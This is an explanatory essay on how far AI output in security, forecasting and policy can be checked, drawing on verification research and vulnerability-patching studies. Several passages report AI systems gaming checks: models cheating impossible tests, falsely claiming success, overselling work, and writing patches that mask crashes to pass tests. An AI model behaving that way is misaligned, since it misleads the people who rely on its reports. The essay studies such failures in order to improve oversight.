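# How far AI work on security, forecasting, governance and strategy can be checked

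## What makes one AI output easier to check than another?

Companies, governments and researchers now use AI to find and repair software flaws, estimate the probability of future events, draft rules and advise on strategy. The person who receives the result often could not have produced it, at least not in the time available, and so needs another way to find out whether it is correct, ideally before anyone relies on it. An output's checkability is how reliably, quickly and cheaply someone other than its producer can tell whether it is correct. Checkability varies greatly between kinds of work, as three invented examples illustrate.

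Suppose an AI system writes a patch, a small change to a program, to stop a web server from crashing when it receives an overlong request. An engineer can test the patch by sending the same request again. If the server still crashes, the patch has failed. The test takes minutes and little computing time, and anyone else who has the code can repeat it.

Suppose the system forecasts a 70% chance that a ceasefire will hold until the end of next year. Nobody can test the forecast until then, when anyone can easily look up whether the ceasefire held. But one result is weak evidence of the system's skill, since an event with a 70% probability fails to happen three times in ten. Only a long run of forecasts, scored against what happened, can show that the system forecasts badly.

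Last, the system writes a memo advising a ministry to restrict exports of chip-making equipment. The ministry does so, and five years later a rival country has its own equipment industry. The restriction may have caused this, or it may have delayed an industry that would have emerged anyway. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the restriction, the officials who knew the case best have moved on, and historians may still disagree about what the policy was for.

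The ground truth of an output is the fact that settles whether it was right, such as a crash or the collapse of a ceasefire. For the memo, it would be a comparison between two histories, only one of which happens. The AI researcher Jan Leike described a common intermediate case in a 2023 talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The ground truth exists, but the people who need it usually cannot get it, so they build proxies, for instance by paying raters to judge which of two answers is better.

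Someone without the ground truth can still check either the output itself or the process that produced it. The engineer who runs the patch is doing an output check. In a process check, a reviewer examines which sources the memo draws on, what it assumes about the rival country, and whether its conclusion follows. A process check is possible for almost any output on the day it arrives, which is why so much of the scrutiny of strategic work takes this form. Its weakness is that an answer can be wrong even when the reasoning is careful, or right even when the reasoning is careless.

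No check finds everything. A check's detection rate is the share of wrong outputs it catches, and a wrong output that passes is an undetected error. Suppose the AI system delivers 100 patches, 20 of them are wrong, and testing catches 15 of those. The detection rate is 75%, and 5 of the 85 patches that pass are wrong, about one in seventeen. The engineer sees the 15 failures but can't tell from her test results whether she missed 5 errors or none. To estimate a detection rate, somebody has to know which outputs are wrong by some other means, for example by planting known errors and counting how many the check finds.

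### Five conditions for easy verification

The most widely used account of what makes a check good comes from AI training. In reinforcement learning, a system makes many attempts at a task, a checker scores each attempt, and the training process adjusts the system towards whatever scored well, so it can't work without a usable checker. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, lists five properties that make a task suitable for this kind of training. The entries for the three examples are judgements rather than measurements.

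| Wei's condition | Patch | Forecast | Policy memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is | Mostly: the crash stops and the rest still works | Yes, if the question has precise wording | No: readers differ about the aim |
| Speed: a check takes seconds | Seconds to minutes | Only after the event | Years, if ever |
| Scale: many checks can run at once | Yes | Yes, once the events have happened | No: each memo needs an expert reader |
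| Low noise: the check tracks real quality closely | Good for the known crash, weaker for behaviour nobody tested | Poor for one forecast, better for hundreds | Poor |
| Graded reward: solutions can be ranked, not only passed or failed | Partly, by share of tests passed | Yes, by distance from the outcome | Only by opinion |

Wei derives what he calls verifier's law from these conditions: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI on it, and AI will eventually solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. His favourite example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes candidate solutions, tests them and improves on the best. One of its problems, finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven equal smaller hexagons, meets all five conditions.

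Wei's main historical evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and that these are easy to verify. But he also notes that benchmarks which fail the first four conditions struggle to become popular. This weakens the evidence, because a record made up almost entirely of checkable tasks cannot show how AI does on the others. The argument from training is stronger. *benchmarking real work*, a LessWrong post, makes the related point that existing evaluations include too few tasks that are hard to evaluate, while long software projects contain many. Good scores on checkable tasks are therefore a poor guide to the quality of a policy memo.

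Wei points out that work done in advance can also make every later check easy. An answer key does this for a competition math problem, and a thorough set of test cases does it for code that would be tedious to read. Sometimes preparation helps only a little. A list of famous Dutch footballers speeds up checking answers to "name a Dutch soccer player", but a correct answer may be missing from the list.

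The quality of the attempts also affects how easily they can be checked. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a 2026 LessWrong post, describes asking 12 models spanning three years of progress to reproduce the same piece of research. The earliest attempts were so far from correct that a checker would have had nothing to grade, and the task would have looked unverifiable. Finer measurement showed a steady trend, while judging attempts only as useful or useless suggested a sudden jump. The post covers only one task, but it is a good reason to take Wei's fifth condition seriously.

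### Why some outputs resist checking

A task can miss these conditions because checking takes too much time or money. Wei gives the example of an essay, where verifying every statement may take longer than writing it. Leike gives the example of nutritional supplements, where a buyer would need laboratory equipment to learn whether a pill contains the ingredients on its label. More money or cheaper expert labour would solve this problem, so AI itself will probably make these checks practical sooner than other kinds.

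Slowness makes an output hard to check in a different way. Wei notes that anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but verifying whether it benefits a general population would take years. A bigger budget would pay for a larger trial but wouldn't shorten it. Checking the ceasefire forecast also requires waiting, but the problem is milder because the answer arrives on a known date.

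Some outputs have no agreed criterion for judging them. If one minister wants to preserve a technological lead and another wants export revenue, they can accept every fact in a memo and still disagree about whether its advice is good. Spending more time or money on checking doesn't help until someone decides what the advice should achieve.

The producer can also game the check by shaping the work to pass rather than to be right, which can ruin a check that is easy, fast and agreed on. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) reports, from one practitioner's experience, that current systems often oversell their work, fail to mention problems and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on larger and harder tasks. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites similar results from developers' own tests, published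 in the system cards that accompany new models. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Because these tasks had no honest way to pass, the figures are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary work.

Bowkis and his co-authors at the UK's AI Security Institute are more worried about a slower version of the same effect. Training that rewards human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose that, among the 100 patches, training against the tests cuts the 15 errors that testing catches to 3 and leaves the other 5. The engineer now sees a fifth as many failures and correctly concludes that the system has improved. But the detection rate has fallen from 75% to 37.5%, and she still ships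 5 bad patches.

### From crisp to fuzzy

Leike proposed in 2024 that research tasks lie on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, and Bowkis and colleagues give working definitions of the two ends. A crisp task, such as a mathematical proof, has clear evaluation criteria, so success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the correct answer. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, lacks such criteria, so reasonable experts may disagree. A task can be fuzzy because its goal is unclear, or because it is hard to tell whether anyone has reached a clear goal, and *benchmarking real work* treats these two cases separately.

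Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Almost anyone can see whether there is a bus in a photograph, though almost nobody could write down a rule for recognising one. Bowkis and colleagues separate fuzzy tasks that are easy to supervise from those that are hard to supervise, where human judgement is systematically flawed. Adding reviewers helps when their mistakes are random, because the mistakes tend to cancel, but ten reviewers who share a blind spot are about as good as one. Most advice on strategy probably falls into the hard-to-supervise group.

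Science has made progress on such tasks for centuries because later work exposes earlier mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues note that this kind of correction works well where hypotheses are easy to test, as in physics, and less well in fields such as psychology. Relying on it also requires being able to recover from mistakes made before the correction arrives. An operator can replace a bad patch next week and a forecaster can learn from a miss, but a ministry that acts on a bad memo may not be able to rebuild a market it has closed.

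Few tasks are entirely crisp or entirely fuzzy. The patch looks crisp, but someone has to decide whether the server should reject, shorten or record an overlong request before anyone can test whether the patch is correct. A reader's comment under Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) argues that a model writing a large program makes dozens of such judgements, too many for anyone to check them all. Leike himself describes researchers turning fuzzy questions into measurable ones. To estimate how well a model behaves, for example, one AI system tries to provoke it into misconduct and another grades the transcript. He calls this measure very imperfect but the best available. He reports little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", although his team at Anthropic devoted a good part of its 2025 research on supervising AI to them.

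### Is checking easier than producing?

Much of the hope for delegating work to AI rests on the general claim that people can evaluate work more easily than they can do it. In its textbook, the French AI safety centre CeSIA treats this as a requirement for supervising AI on tasks too complex for experts to evaluate unaided.

Checking work is often easier than doing it. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), written when he was at OpenAI, Leike observes that spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never have played in, buyers can compare smartphones they could not build, and employers judge their staff in far less time than the staff spend working. Mathematics has more extreme examples. John D. Cook writes in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that it takes a split second to confirm that two proposed 1,000-digit primes multiply to a given number,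 but it is practically impossible to recover them from the product. For some optimisation problems, the solver can also supply a certificate, extra data that proves the solution is the best possible, so a phone can verify what a large computer found.

Leike's most quantitative case for the principle that evaluation is easier than generation is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. A paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, if four reviewers spend three hours each. Separate committees judging the same papers agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time, but two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would still agree on about 62% of them. Agreement also shows only that reviewers share a standard, not that the papers are correct. Leike claims only that the principle holds for writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

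The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks the everyday cases are a biased sample. His *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* starts from NP, the class of computational problems whose solutions are easy to verify. Most computer scientists believe that many problems in NP are hard to solve, which would make checking easier than producing for those problems. People who know this tend to conclude that checking is easier in general, but outside NP it can be harder. For example, anyone can write a program that halts, meaning that it finishes instead of running forever, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it halts.

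Several readers replied under the post that this compares unlike things, because the producer picks one convenient program while the verifier has to cope with all of them. In practice the verifier can be choosy too. One critic gave the example of a pile of sand that must be more than six inches tall. Confirming the height of a 6.000001-inch pile would take a very precise instrument, but the recipient could just ask for a taller pile. Likewise, a verifier who can't tell whether a program halts could ask for a different program. Another reader's example was a number that is the product of exactly two primes, which is easy to make but very hard to recognise unless the maker also hands over the primes. A formal result by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato fits these replies. They compared finding true statements about a program's behaviour with checking given statements, using arbitrary programs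 for both tasks. They proved the two tasks equivalent when the set of possible statements is finite, and they made precise the common belief that finding is harder.

Wentworth replied that sending back doubtful cases works only if they look doubtful, and an adversary searches for work that seems clearly fine to the verifier but is not. In his view, reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers do not have to catch every mistake. If a missed mistake carried a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. The critic responded that on those terms nobody would feel competent to write papers either, and that delegation needs only a meaningful probability of catching fraud. Leike had conceded part of Wentworth's point in his own essay, writing that inputs constructed by an adversary may be much harder to evaluate. If a reviewer suspects that code is malicious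 and so cannot safely run it, he wrote, rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding the hidden flaw.

Wentworth held that writing secure software is easier than verifying that a given piece of software is secure. His critic agreed about arbitrary software, but argued that a flaw that is hard to find is quite easy to confirm once someone has correctly pointed it out. One AI system could therefore look for faults in another's work, and people would need to judge only the faults it reports. A third participant in the exchange objected that repeatedly finding and fixing faults never shows that none remain, which is what people want to know. Cook makes the same observation about mathematics, where it is typically easier to show that a solution exists than that none does.

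They also disagreed about what would count as evidence. The critic had never seen a flaw that stayed hard to recognise once someone pointed it out. The critic had also looked at entries to a contest for innocent-looking malicious code, and laypeople could understand them quickly once the trick was explained. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such flaws even if they were common. He offered the unreliability of juries as indirect evidence, though another reader pointed out that jurors may misunderstand or ignore the legal criteria rather than misjudge the arguments. The critic's argument is stronger for software, because someone who claims a flaw can prove it by attacking the system. No such test can settle an argument about the memo, so the lack of known counterexamples is much weaker evidence there.

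In 2024 Wentworth extended his case to ordinary purchases. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, which contrasts his views with those of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, he estimates that if he picked a household object at random and researched it in depth, he would usually find faults he had not noticed and would have paid to avoid. One can object that this changes the claim, because a buyer who misses a refrigerator's faults shows that checking is hard, but building a better refrigerator would still be harder. A reply in the post's discussion is that this comparison doesn't matter for dangerous AI systems, because if safety depends on even one property that people cannot verify, that is enough to stop them from handing over the job of making the system safe.

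Two more of Wentworth's examples apply directly to strategic advice. In the first, a hundred workers build a product that works only if every part does. The product fails, and the worker who made one connector cannot tell, even afterwards, whether his part was at fault. In the second, a shopper wants the refrigerator that best serves his long-term values. A mathematical proof that he had found it would not help him, because he does not understand those values well enough to tell whether the proof assumes the right ones. The ministry with its export memo has both problems. How much this should worry the ministry depends on how much harm one undetected error would do, and on whether it would have judged any better by writing the memo itself.

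## How are an AI's vulnerability reports and patches checked?

An engineer who repeats an attack, as with the crashing web server, learns more from some flaws than from others. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in mruby, a compact implementation of the Ruby programming language, listed in the public register of software flaws as CVE-2022-1276. A compiler translates each Ruby program into simple instructions, which a virtual machine carries out. When a program calls a function with up to 14 arguments, the compiler passes them one by one, and from 15 upwards it packs them into a single list. In one kind of assignment, two further values count towards the total, so packing should start at 13 ordinary arguments, but a wrong constant made it start at 14. With exactly 13, the compiler therefore passed 15 values separately. Because the count was 15, the virtual machine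 treated an ordinary value as the address of a list and read memory it should not have accessed.

### Confirming the report

A person or AI system reporting this flaw can attach a proof of vulnerability, here a short Ruby program that makes the offending assignment. The project's maintainers run it on a copy of mruby they built with a memory-error detector such as AddressSanitizer. The detector checks each memory access as the program runs, and stops the program with a report when one goes out of bounds. Without the detector, the program might keep running and print plausible output. The maintainers don't have to trust the reporter or follow the reporter's reasoning, because the crash happens on their own machine.

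A careless run can still miss a real flaw. The best evidence comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025 for systems that find and patch flaws without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) examines the code and logs of all seven finalists. One flaw crashed its program only on the second run, so systems that tried each proof once discarded valid ones. Another, an integer overflow, needed a detector other than AddressSanitizer, and only one team handled it correctly.

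Many flaws never cause a crash. If a program unpacks an archive and lets a file name inside it point outside the destination folder, an attacker can overwrite files elsewhere, and a memory-error detector won't catch it. The proof then has to show the forbidden effect itself, such as a file in the wrong place. *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) also requires the proof to enter by a route that the real product offers. It labels each run reproduced, blocked or inconclusive. Without the "inconclusive" label, a checker could mistake a timeout or a broken build for safety, because either one also stops an exploit from working.

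A working exploit can confirm that a reported flaw is real, but the lack of one doesn't show that the report is false. In the contest, finalists also had to judge 13 alerts from code-scanning tools, 5 of them false. Three teams accepted an alert mainly when it matched a working exploit, so they had no way to reject the false ones. Two teams that relied on a language model's judgement could answer all 13, and got 10 and 9 right.

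Even a successful proof may not show that a bug is a security problem. An input that crashes a function in a test setup may never reach that function in a real installation. The crash may be of little use to an attacker. Or the behaviour may fall outside the project's security boundary, which separates what the software is meant to withstand from what its users must guard against themselves.

In May 2026 Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the widely used data-transfer tool and library curl, received the results of a scan of curl by Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusually strong security skills. According to heise's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*, the scan listed five findings, and Stenberg's team spent a few hours on them. They confirmed one vulnerability, of low severity. Another finding was an ordinary bug, and the other three described behaviour that curl's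 documentation for programmers already explained. A crash can't settle a dispute over findings like those three, because the answer depends on what callers are entitled to expect from the library.

A larger batch had similar results. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) reports that the team reached a first verdict on 45 findings and confirmed 5 (11%) as vulnerabilities. They classed 36 as plain bugs and 3 as not even bugs. The remaining finding had the problem backwards, and its recommended change would have introduced the flaw it warned about. The 11% was below curl's average for reports in 2026, but it also depends on what the maintainers count as a vulnerability. Stenberg says they now dismiss far-fetched cases as plain bugs more often than they used to.

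### What the Glasswing figures measure

The largest public test of AI bug-finding is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to let selected organisations use Mythos Preview defensively before similar models became widely available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May, reports that Mythos Preview scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and produced 23,019 candidates, 6,202 of which it rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that no one has yet reviewed. Six independent security firms assessed 1,752 of the 6,202, with Anthropic handling a few cases itself. Of these, they judged 90.6% valid and confirmed 62.4% as high or critical.

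The firms reproduced each flaw, reassessed its severity, looked for an existing fix and wrote a report for the maintainers. People other than the producer therefore checked the output itself, and a 90.6% pass rate is impressive for claims about unfamiliar code. But reviewers had reached only 28% of the candidates that the model rated high or critical. From these, Anthropic projected that the scan had found nearly 3,900 flaws of that severity, which assumes that the unreviewed candidates hold up as often as the reviewed ones. If the firms started with the most convincing cases, the true number is lower. The pass rate also doesn't cover the 1,129 findings that Anthropic sent without review to maintainers who asked to see them straight away. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes Anthropic's total for the same day as 1,596 vulnerabilities disclosed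 across 281 projects, 97 of them patched. If that total includes the unreviewed findings, they made up about seven in ten of the disclosures.

The 90.6% is the share of the model's reports that were right, not the share of existing flaws that it found. The Mythos scan of curl in May yielded one vulnerability. Five months later, Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced a release that would fix 22. Some of these may be newer than the scan, but the short list from May probably did not show how many flaws curl had.

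VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, has audited Anthropic's ledger of individual findings. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 26,153 candidates about five months into the project, of which 2,736 had reached the ledger. Anthropic had marked 202 of these as fixed and withdrawn 245. Garrity argues that having more withdrawals than fixes casts doubt on the true-positive rate, which Anthropic by then put at 91.4%.

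That argument is weaker than it looks, because rejecting a bad report can take an afternoon, while fixing a good one takes weeks. Early withdrawals will therefore tend to outnumber early fixes even if most reports are sound. Withdrawals make up 9% of all entries in the ledger, about what one would expect from a 91% rate. But most of the remaining entries were still open, and some of those may also turn out to be wrong.

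Garrity's comparison of severity ratings is harder to dismiss. Among findings that both had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. The security firms had also lowered many of the model's ratings in May, so the disagreement is not only due to maintainers defending their own code. Overworked volunteers use severity ratings to decide which flaw to look at first, and the ratings give little guidance when nearly all of them are high. The audit also found 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck had noticed similar cases in June, including an OpenSSL flaw that another group, AISLE, had already found and fixed. VulnCheck also could not reconcile the ledger's 202 fixes with the 421 on Anthropic's dashboard.

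Organisations that checked findings in their own code reported better results than curl did. According to Anthropic's update, Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's traffic infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs with the model, 400 of them high or critical, and considered its false-positive rate better than that of human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser. Both accounts appear in Anthropic's own announcement, and Cloudflare is a partner in the programme. Mozilla's fixes are still good evidence, because its engineers had to decide that each of the 271 was worth changing the browser for. A company's security team also knows its boundary in advance, whereas an outside scanner has to guess it.

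### The backlog of known flaws

By 22 May, Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 flaws rated high or critical, and they had patched 75. It had confirmed another 827 that it had not yet managed to report. The company gives several reasons for the low number of patches. The 90 days its policy allows maintainers had not run out, some projects fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were short of time, partly because they were receiving many poor AI-generated reports from elsewhere. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws from the scan took two weeks to patch on average.

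More time has helped somewhat. As of 2 November, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 disclosed vulnerabilities across 680 projects and knew of patches for 629. The patched share had doubled since May, from 6% to 12%, but the number of vulnerabilities without a known patch had tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Here too, the count will miss some silent fixes, and some of the open reports will prove invalid.

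Not every backlog grows this way. Customers of an Anthropic product for scanning private code patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks, using a weaker model. Anthropic says the main reason is that companies fix their own code with their own staff, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a slower process of confidential disclosure.

In the opinion paper *After Cheap Discovery*, independent researcher Sistany (2026) argues that the flaws left in a backlog are worse than average because teams make the easy fixes first. A fix tends to be hard when the flaw is in the basic design or when many other components depend on the faulty one, and an attacker may find such a flaw especially useful for the same reason. Sistany concedes a large exception, since a memory error in code that reads untrusted files is usually easy to repair and also valuable to attackers.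 Sistany claims only that the backlog leans towards design flaws, and no measurement yet shows how far. A second point, which needs less evidence, is that a list of confirmed, reproducible, unfixed flaws would save an attacker most of the work, and teams usually keep such lists in the same tracking system as everything else.

Sistany's only broad figures are about a later step, when organisations install existing patches. Citing Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, he writes that organisations fully fixed 26% of the flaws known to be under active attack in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. These figures are weak evidence about whether maintainers can write patches fast enough, but they suggest that work after discovery was already falling behind before Glasswing began.

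If writing patches is what delays maintainers, AI could write those too. Sistany notes that researchers now report success rates above 80% for their systems on benchmarks of C and C++ flaws. But they normally count a patch as successful if it stops the original proof of vulnerability from working and passes the project's existing tests.

### Does the patch remove the flaw?

A correct patch must stop the flaw in all its variants, including on inputs nobody has tried yet, and leave the rest of the program's behavior unchanged. The mruby flaw shows how a patch can fail at both and still look finished. The developers corrected the compiler's packing rule. An AI agent left the rule alone and added a check in the virtual machine, where the crash occurred, that the value is a list. This stopped the reported crash, but other routines in the virtual machine also read arguments, and Shen and colleagues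 found that a similar assignment to an array still caused an illegal read. The new check also lets the first loose argument through if it happens to be a list. The program then treats that list as the complete set of arguments and computes a wrong answer without crashing.

The final of the AI Cyber Challenge, in August 2025, used 63 vulnerabilities, most of them written by hand for the contest so that no model could have seen the fix in its training data. Zhang and colleagues later ran two baseline agents under laboratory conditions to see which of these vulnerabilities ordinary tools could patch. One was an August 2025 version of Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and the other was MultiRetrieval, a minimal program that searches the code and proposes patches. Each agent received a working proof of vulnerability and the crash report, and could make several attempts. Automatic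 checks tested whether the patched program built, whether the proof no longer worked, and whether the project's tests passed. Two experts then reviewed the patches that passed.

Claude Code produced patches that passed all the automatic checks for 53 of the 63 flaws, but 20 of those patches were wrong. MultiRetrieval did so for 57 flaws, and 26 of those patches were wrong. Counting each flaw once, Claude Code ended up without a correct patch for 30 flaws, and the automatic checks caught 10 of these failures, a detection rate of about a third. For MultiRetrieval, the checks caught 6 of 32, less than a fifth. The rates are this low partly because the agents could keep trying until a patch passed.

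The experts found that some patches hid the symptom, such as by capping the number of times a loop could run instead of fixing the fault that kept it from ending. Others blocked one path to the flaw but left a second open. Some broke things that no test covered. For example, one patch to an image library produced wrong colours at the edges of pictures, and another patch introduced a memory leak. Reviewing each agent's patches took about a person-week, while the language-model calls that produced them cost $120 for one agent and $222 for the other. Whether the review is worth the time depends on how much harm an undetected error would do, which a later section discusses.

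The seven competing systems varied far more than the baselines. The share of a team's submitted patches that were correct ran from 23.3% to 100%:

| System's team | Correct patches |
|---|---|
| Shellphish | 100% |
| Team Atlanta (winner) | 83.8% |
| Trail of Bits | 79.2% |
| Theori | 31.7% |
| Fuzzing Brain | 23.3% |

The two low figures come mostly from bursts of bad submissions on one or two challenges. Shellphish's perfect score is probably due partly to strict filtering and partly to which flaws it happened to patch. The more accurate systems generally checked more before submitting. They tested a patch against several proofs, attacked it briefly with random inputs, or had a model criticise it. The organisers had learned from the semifinal, and in the final they ran each patch against every team's proofs. Even so, Zhang and colleagues put the error rate of the stronger systems at 16–21%.

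### Stricter tests

These results come from 2025 models. PatchBench, which Shen and colleagues released in September 2026, tests newer ones on 213 flaws from 32 C and C++ projects. They began with an older benchmark, SEC-bench, on which OpenAI's Codex agent with the GPT-5.6 Sol model passed 97.3% of tasks, and found two reasons to distrust that score. First, about a quarter of the patches by three leading agents closely resembled the fix that the human developers had published, which suggests that the models remembered it. Second, Codex edited a function named in the crash report in 81% of its patches, and it still did so in 64% of the cases where the developers had made their fix outside those functions.

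PatchBench therefore uses only flaws whose proper fix lies outside the functions in the crash report, as in mruby. It moved each old flaw into a newer version of its program and rewrote the surrounding code, after which nearly all signs of memorised patches disappeared. It also provides a correct reference patch for every task, worked out by hand.

One test uses fuzzers, programs that generate large numbers of inputs and detect crashes, to find variants of the flaw. A fuzzer that starts from the original proof and explores close to it typically finds 33 new crashing inputs per flaw, and an undirected one adds about 4. The agent's patch must stop all of these crashes. Another test checks for damage by running inputs that should work normally through both the agent's version and the reference version. The agent's version must raise no memory errors, produce the same output as the reference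 version, and pass every one of the project's own tests that the reference version passes.

| Agent | Stops the original crash | Stops the variants too | Preserves behaviour | Passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis, Team Atlanta's contest system | 92.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 48.4% |
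| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |

Across all 11 agents, 83.1% of patches stopped the original crash, but 45.3% passed every test. Judging patches only by whether they stop the crash also ranks agents wrongly. GPT-5 stops far more of the original crashes than Gemini 3.5 Flash when both run in OpenHands, an open-source agent framework, but it solves slightly fewer tasks. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased Codex's score only from 59.2% to 61.5%. Among patches that stopped the crash but failed the stricter tests, the most common mistake was adding a local check near the crash site, as in mruby. One contest system prevented an overflow in a network-analysis program by deleting the whole feature that contained it.

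The authors deliberately chose cases in which the crash report points to the wrong place, so the 45% figure doesn't show the success rate on everyday flaws. The gap between the weak and the strong check is more useful, and it is wide for every agent. Comparing outputs also catches bad patches that the other checks miss. Without this comparison, the average score rises by 8.1 points, and when the authors inspected the 18 Codex patches that only the comparison had rejected, all 18 were bad. The strong check still accepts some bad patches, because fuzzers never try every input. On manual review, about 7% of the accepted patches from Codex and from Atlantis left the underlying fault partly in place.

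### Checking without a reference patch

PatchBench can compare outputs because each of its tasks comes with a correct patch. A maintainer fixing a new flaw has no such patch. *DEEPDIFF* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) instead uses the flawed program as the reference. The old program presumably does what its users expect except on the inputs that make it crash, so a good patch should change its behaviour only on those inputs.

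One example comes from OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards. The program converts a name into a number and uses the number as a position in a table, without checking that the table is long enough. The developers' fix rejects numbers past the end. A wrong patch gets one condition backwards and rejects every valid name as well. It builds and passes the project's tests, and the program no longer crashes because nothing reaches the table. Running both versions on a valid name exposes the error, because the old program creates a file and the patched one rejects the name.

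Sarker and Lahiri tested the method on 385 patches that all stopped the original crash, of which 134 were correct and 251 were wrong. Running the patched programs on extra inputs and looking only for new crashes or failed builds caught 6% of the wrong patches. Comparing their behaviour with the old program's, on inputs that a language model had designed for each patch, caught 64% but also wrongly flagged 18% of the correct patches. A version in which the model reads the code and describes a difference, without running anything, caught 79% and wrongly flagged 19%. But when the researchers turned these descriptions into real inputs and ran the usable ones, about a third showed no difference.

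If 40 of 100 AI-written patches that pass the ordinary tests were wrong, which is close to Claude Code's rate in the contest study, DeepDiff would flag about 26 of the wrong patches (64%) and 11 of the 60 good ones (18%). A maintainer would have 37 patches to look at more closely, and 14 of the other 63 would still be wrong. The share of bad patches would therefore fall from 40% to about 23% among those not flagged, which is useful but no substitute for review. The real gain could be smaller, because the wrong patches used to measure DeepDiff were correct patches with small errors added, such as a reversed condition or a count that is off by one. An agent that misunderstands where the fault lies makes a different kind of mistake.

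The flawed program's behaviour also doesn't reliably show what the program should do. Developers sometimes change its behaviour on harmless inputs on purpose, for instance to return an error where the old code carried on, and DeepDiff flags these changes too. Sarker and Lahiri attribute only 29% of the false alarms to shortcomings of the comparison itself. Requiring stronger evidence of a visible difference reduced false alarms to 13% while still catching 62% of the wrong patches. The problem would be worse in mruby, where the old program silently computes a wrong answer when the first loose argument is a list, and the agent's patch preserves that answer. A comparison on that input would pass the agent's patch and flag the developers' correct one. Sarker and Lahiri therefore treat a flag as a prompt for human review, and supply the input that produced the difference so the developer can judge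 whether it was intended.

Iranmanesh and colleagues instead test the patch by attacking it. In their system, P2Patch, one AI agent writes a working exploit and a second patches the program. The first agent then looks for other exploits of the same flaw, and later patches must also block each one it finds. This division of labour is close to the one that Wentworth's critic proposed, but the judging is also mostly automatic, because the system runs each exploit to see whether it works. Across 101 known vulnerabilities, the attacking agent found a different working exploit in 41% of runs after the patch had blocked the original one. The final patches blocked 84.7% of the attacks that the agents had never seen and that the official fix stops, compared with 78.1% for patches Claude Code wrote in a single attempt.

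The same study found that human patches have this problem too. In 2016 the developers of plexus-utils, a Java library, fixed the archive flaw described earlier by checking that each file's full path began with the path of the destination folder. The check compared characters rather than folders, so a file bound for a neighbouring folder called "target_EVIL" passed as if it were in "target". Until the developers closed the gap in 2025, any test that replayed the original attack would have shown the flaw as fixed. P2Patch's attacker can also miss such a gap because its search budget is limited. When it finds no further exploit, the authors conclude only that this search failed.

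## Can any check show that no vulnerabilities are left?

The limit on P2Patch's attacking agent applies to every search for flaws. One input that crashes a program proves it has a flaw. The claim that it has no flaws covers every possible input, and tests can try only a tiny fraction of them. Legal compliance has a similar asymmetry, since one violation puts a company in breach, while a claim of compliance covers everything the company does.

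The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked in 1970 that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent, as Böhme (2018) quotes in *STADS*. Even a long clean record can't show that no bugs are left. OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, is among the most scrutinised programs, yet three of the flaws in a 2026 batch date from 1998 to 2000, according to *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*. One of them is older than OpenSSL, which inherited it from an earlier project's code.

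Analysing the code instead of running it doesn't get around the problem in general. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. This follows from Wentworth's example, that no procedure can decide for every program whether it halts. Suppose a tool could always tell whether a program ever writes outside its own memory. To learn whether a program halts, a user could build a new program that simulates it safely and, if the simulation finishes, deliberately writes outside its own memory. The tool would flag the new program exactly when the simulated one halts, so no such tool can exist.

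Rice's theorem rules out a perfect scanner for all programs, but it still allows tools that sometimes return "don't know", estimates of how much a search has missed, and proofs about individual programs.

### How much a clean run is worth

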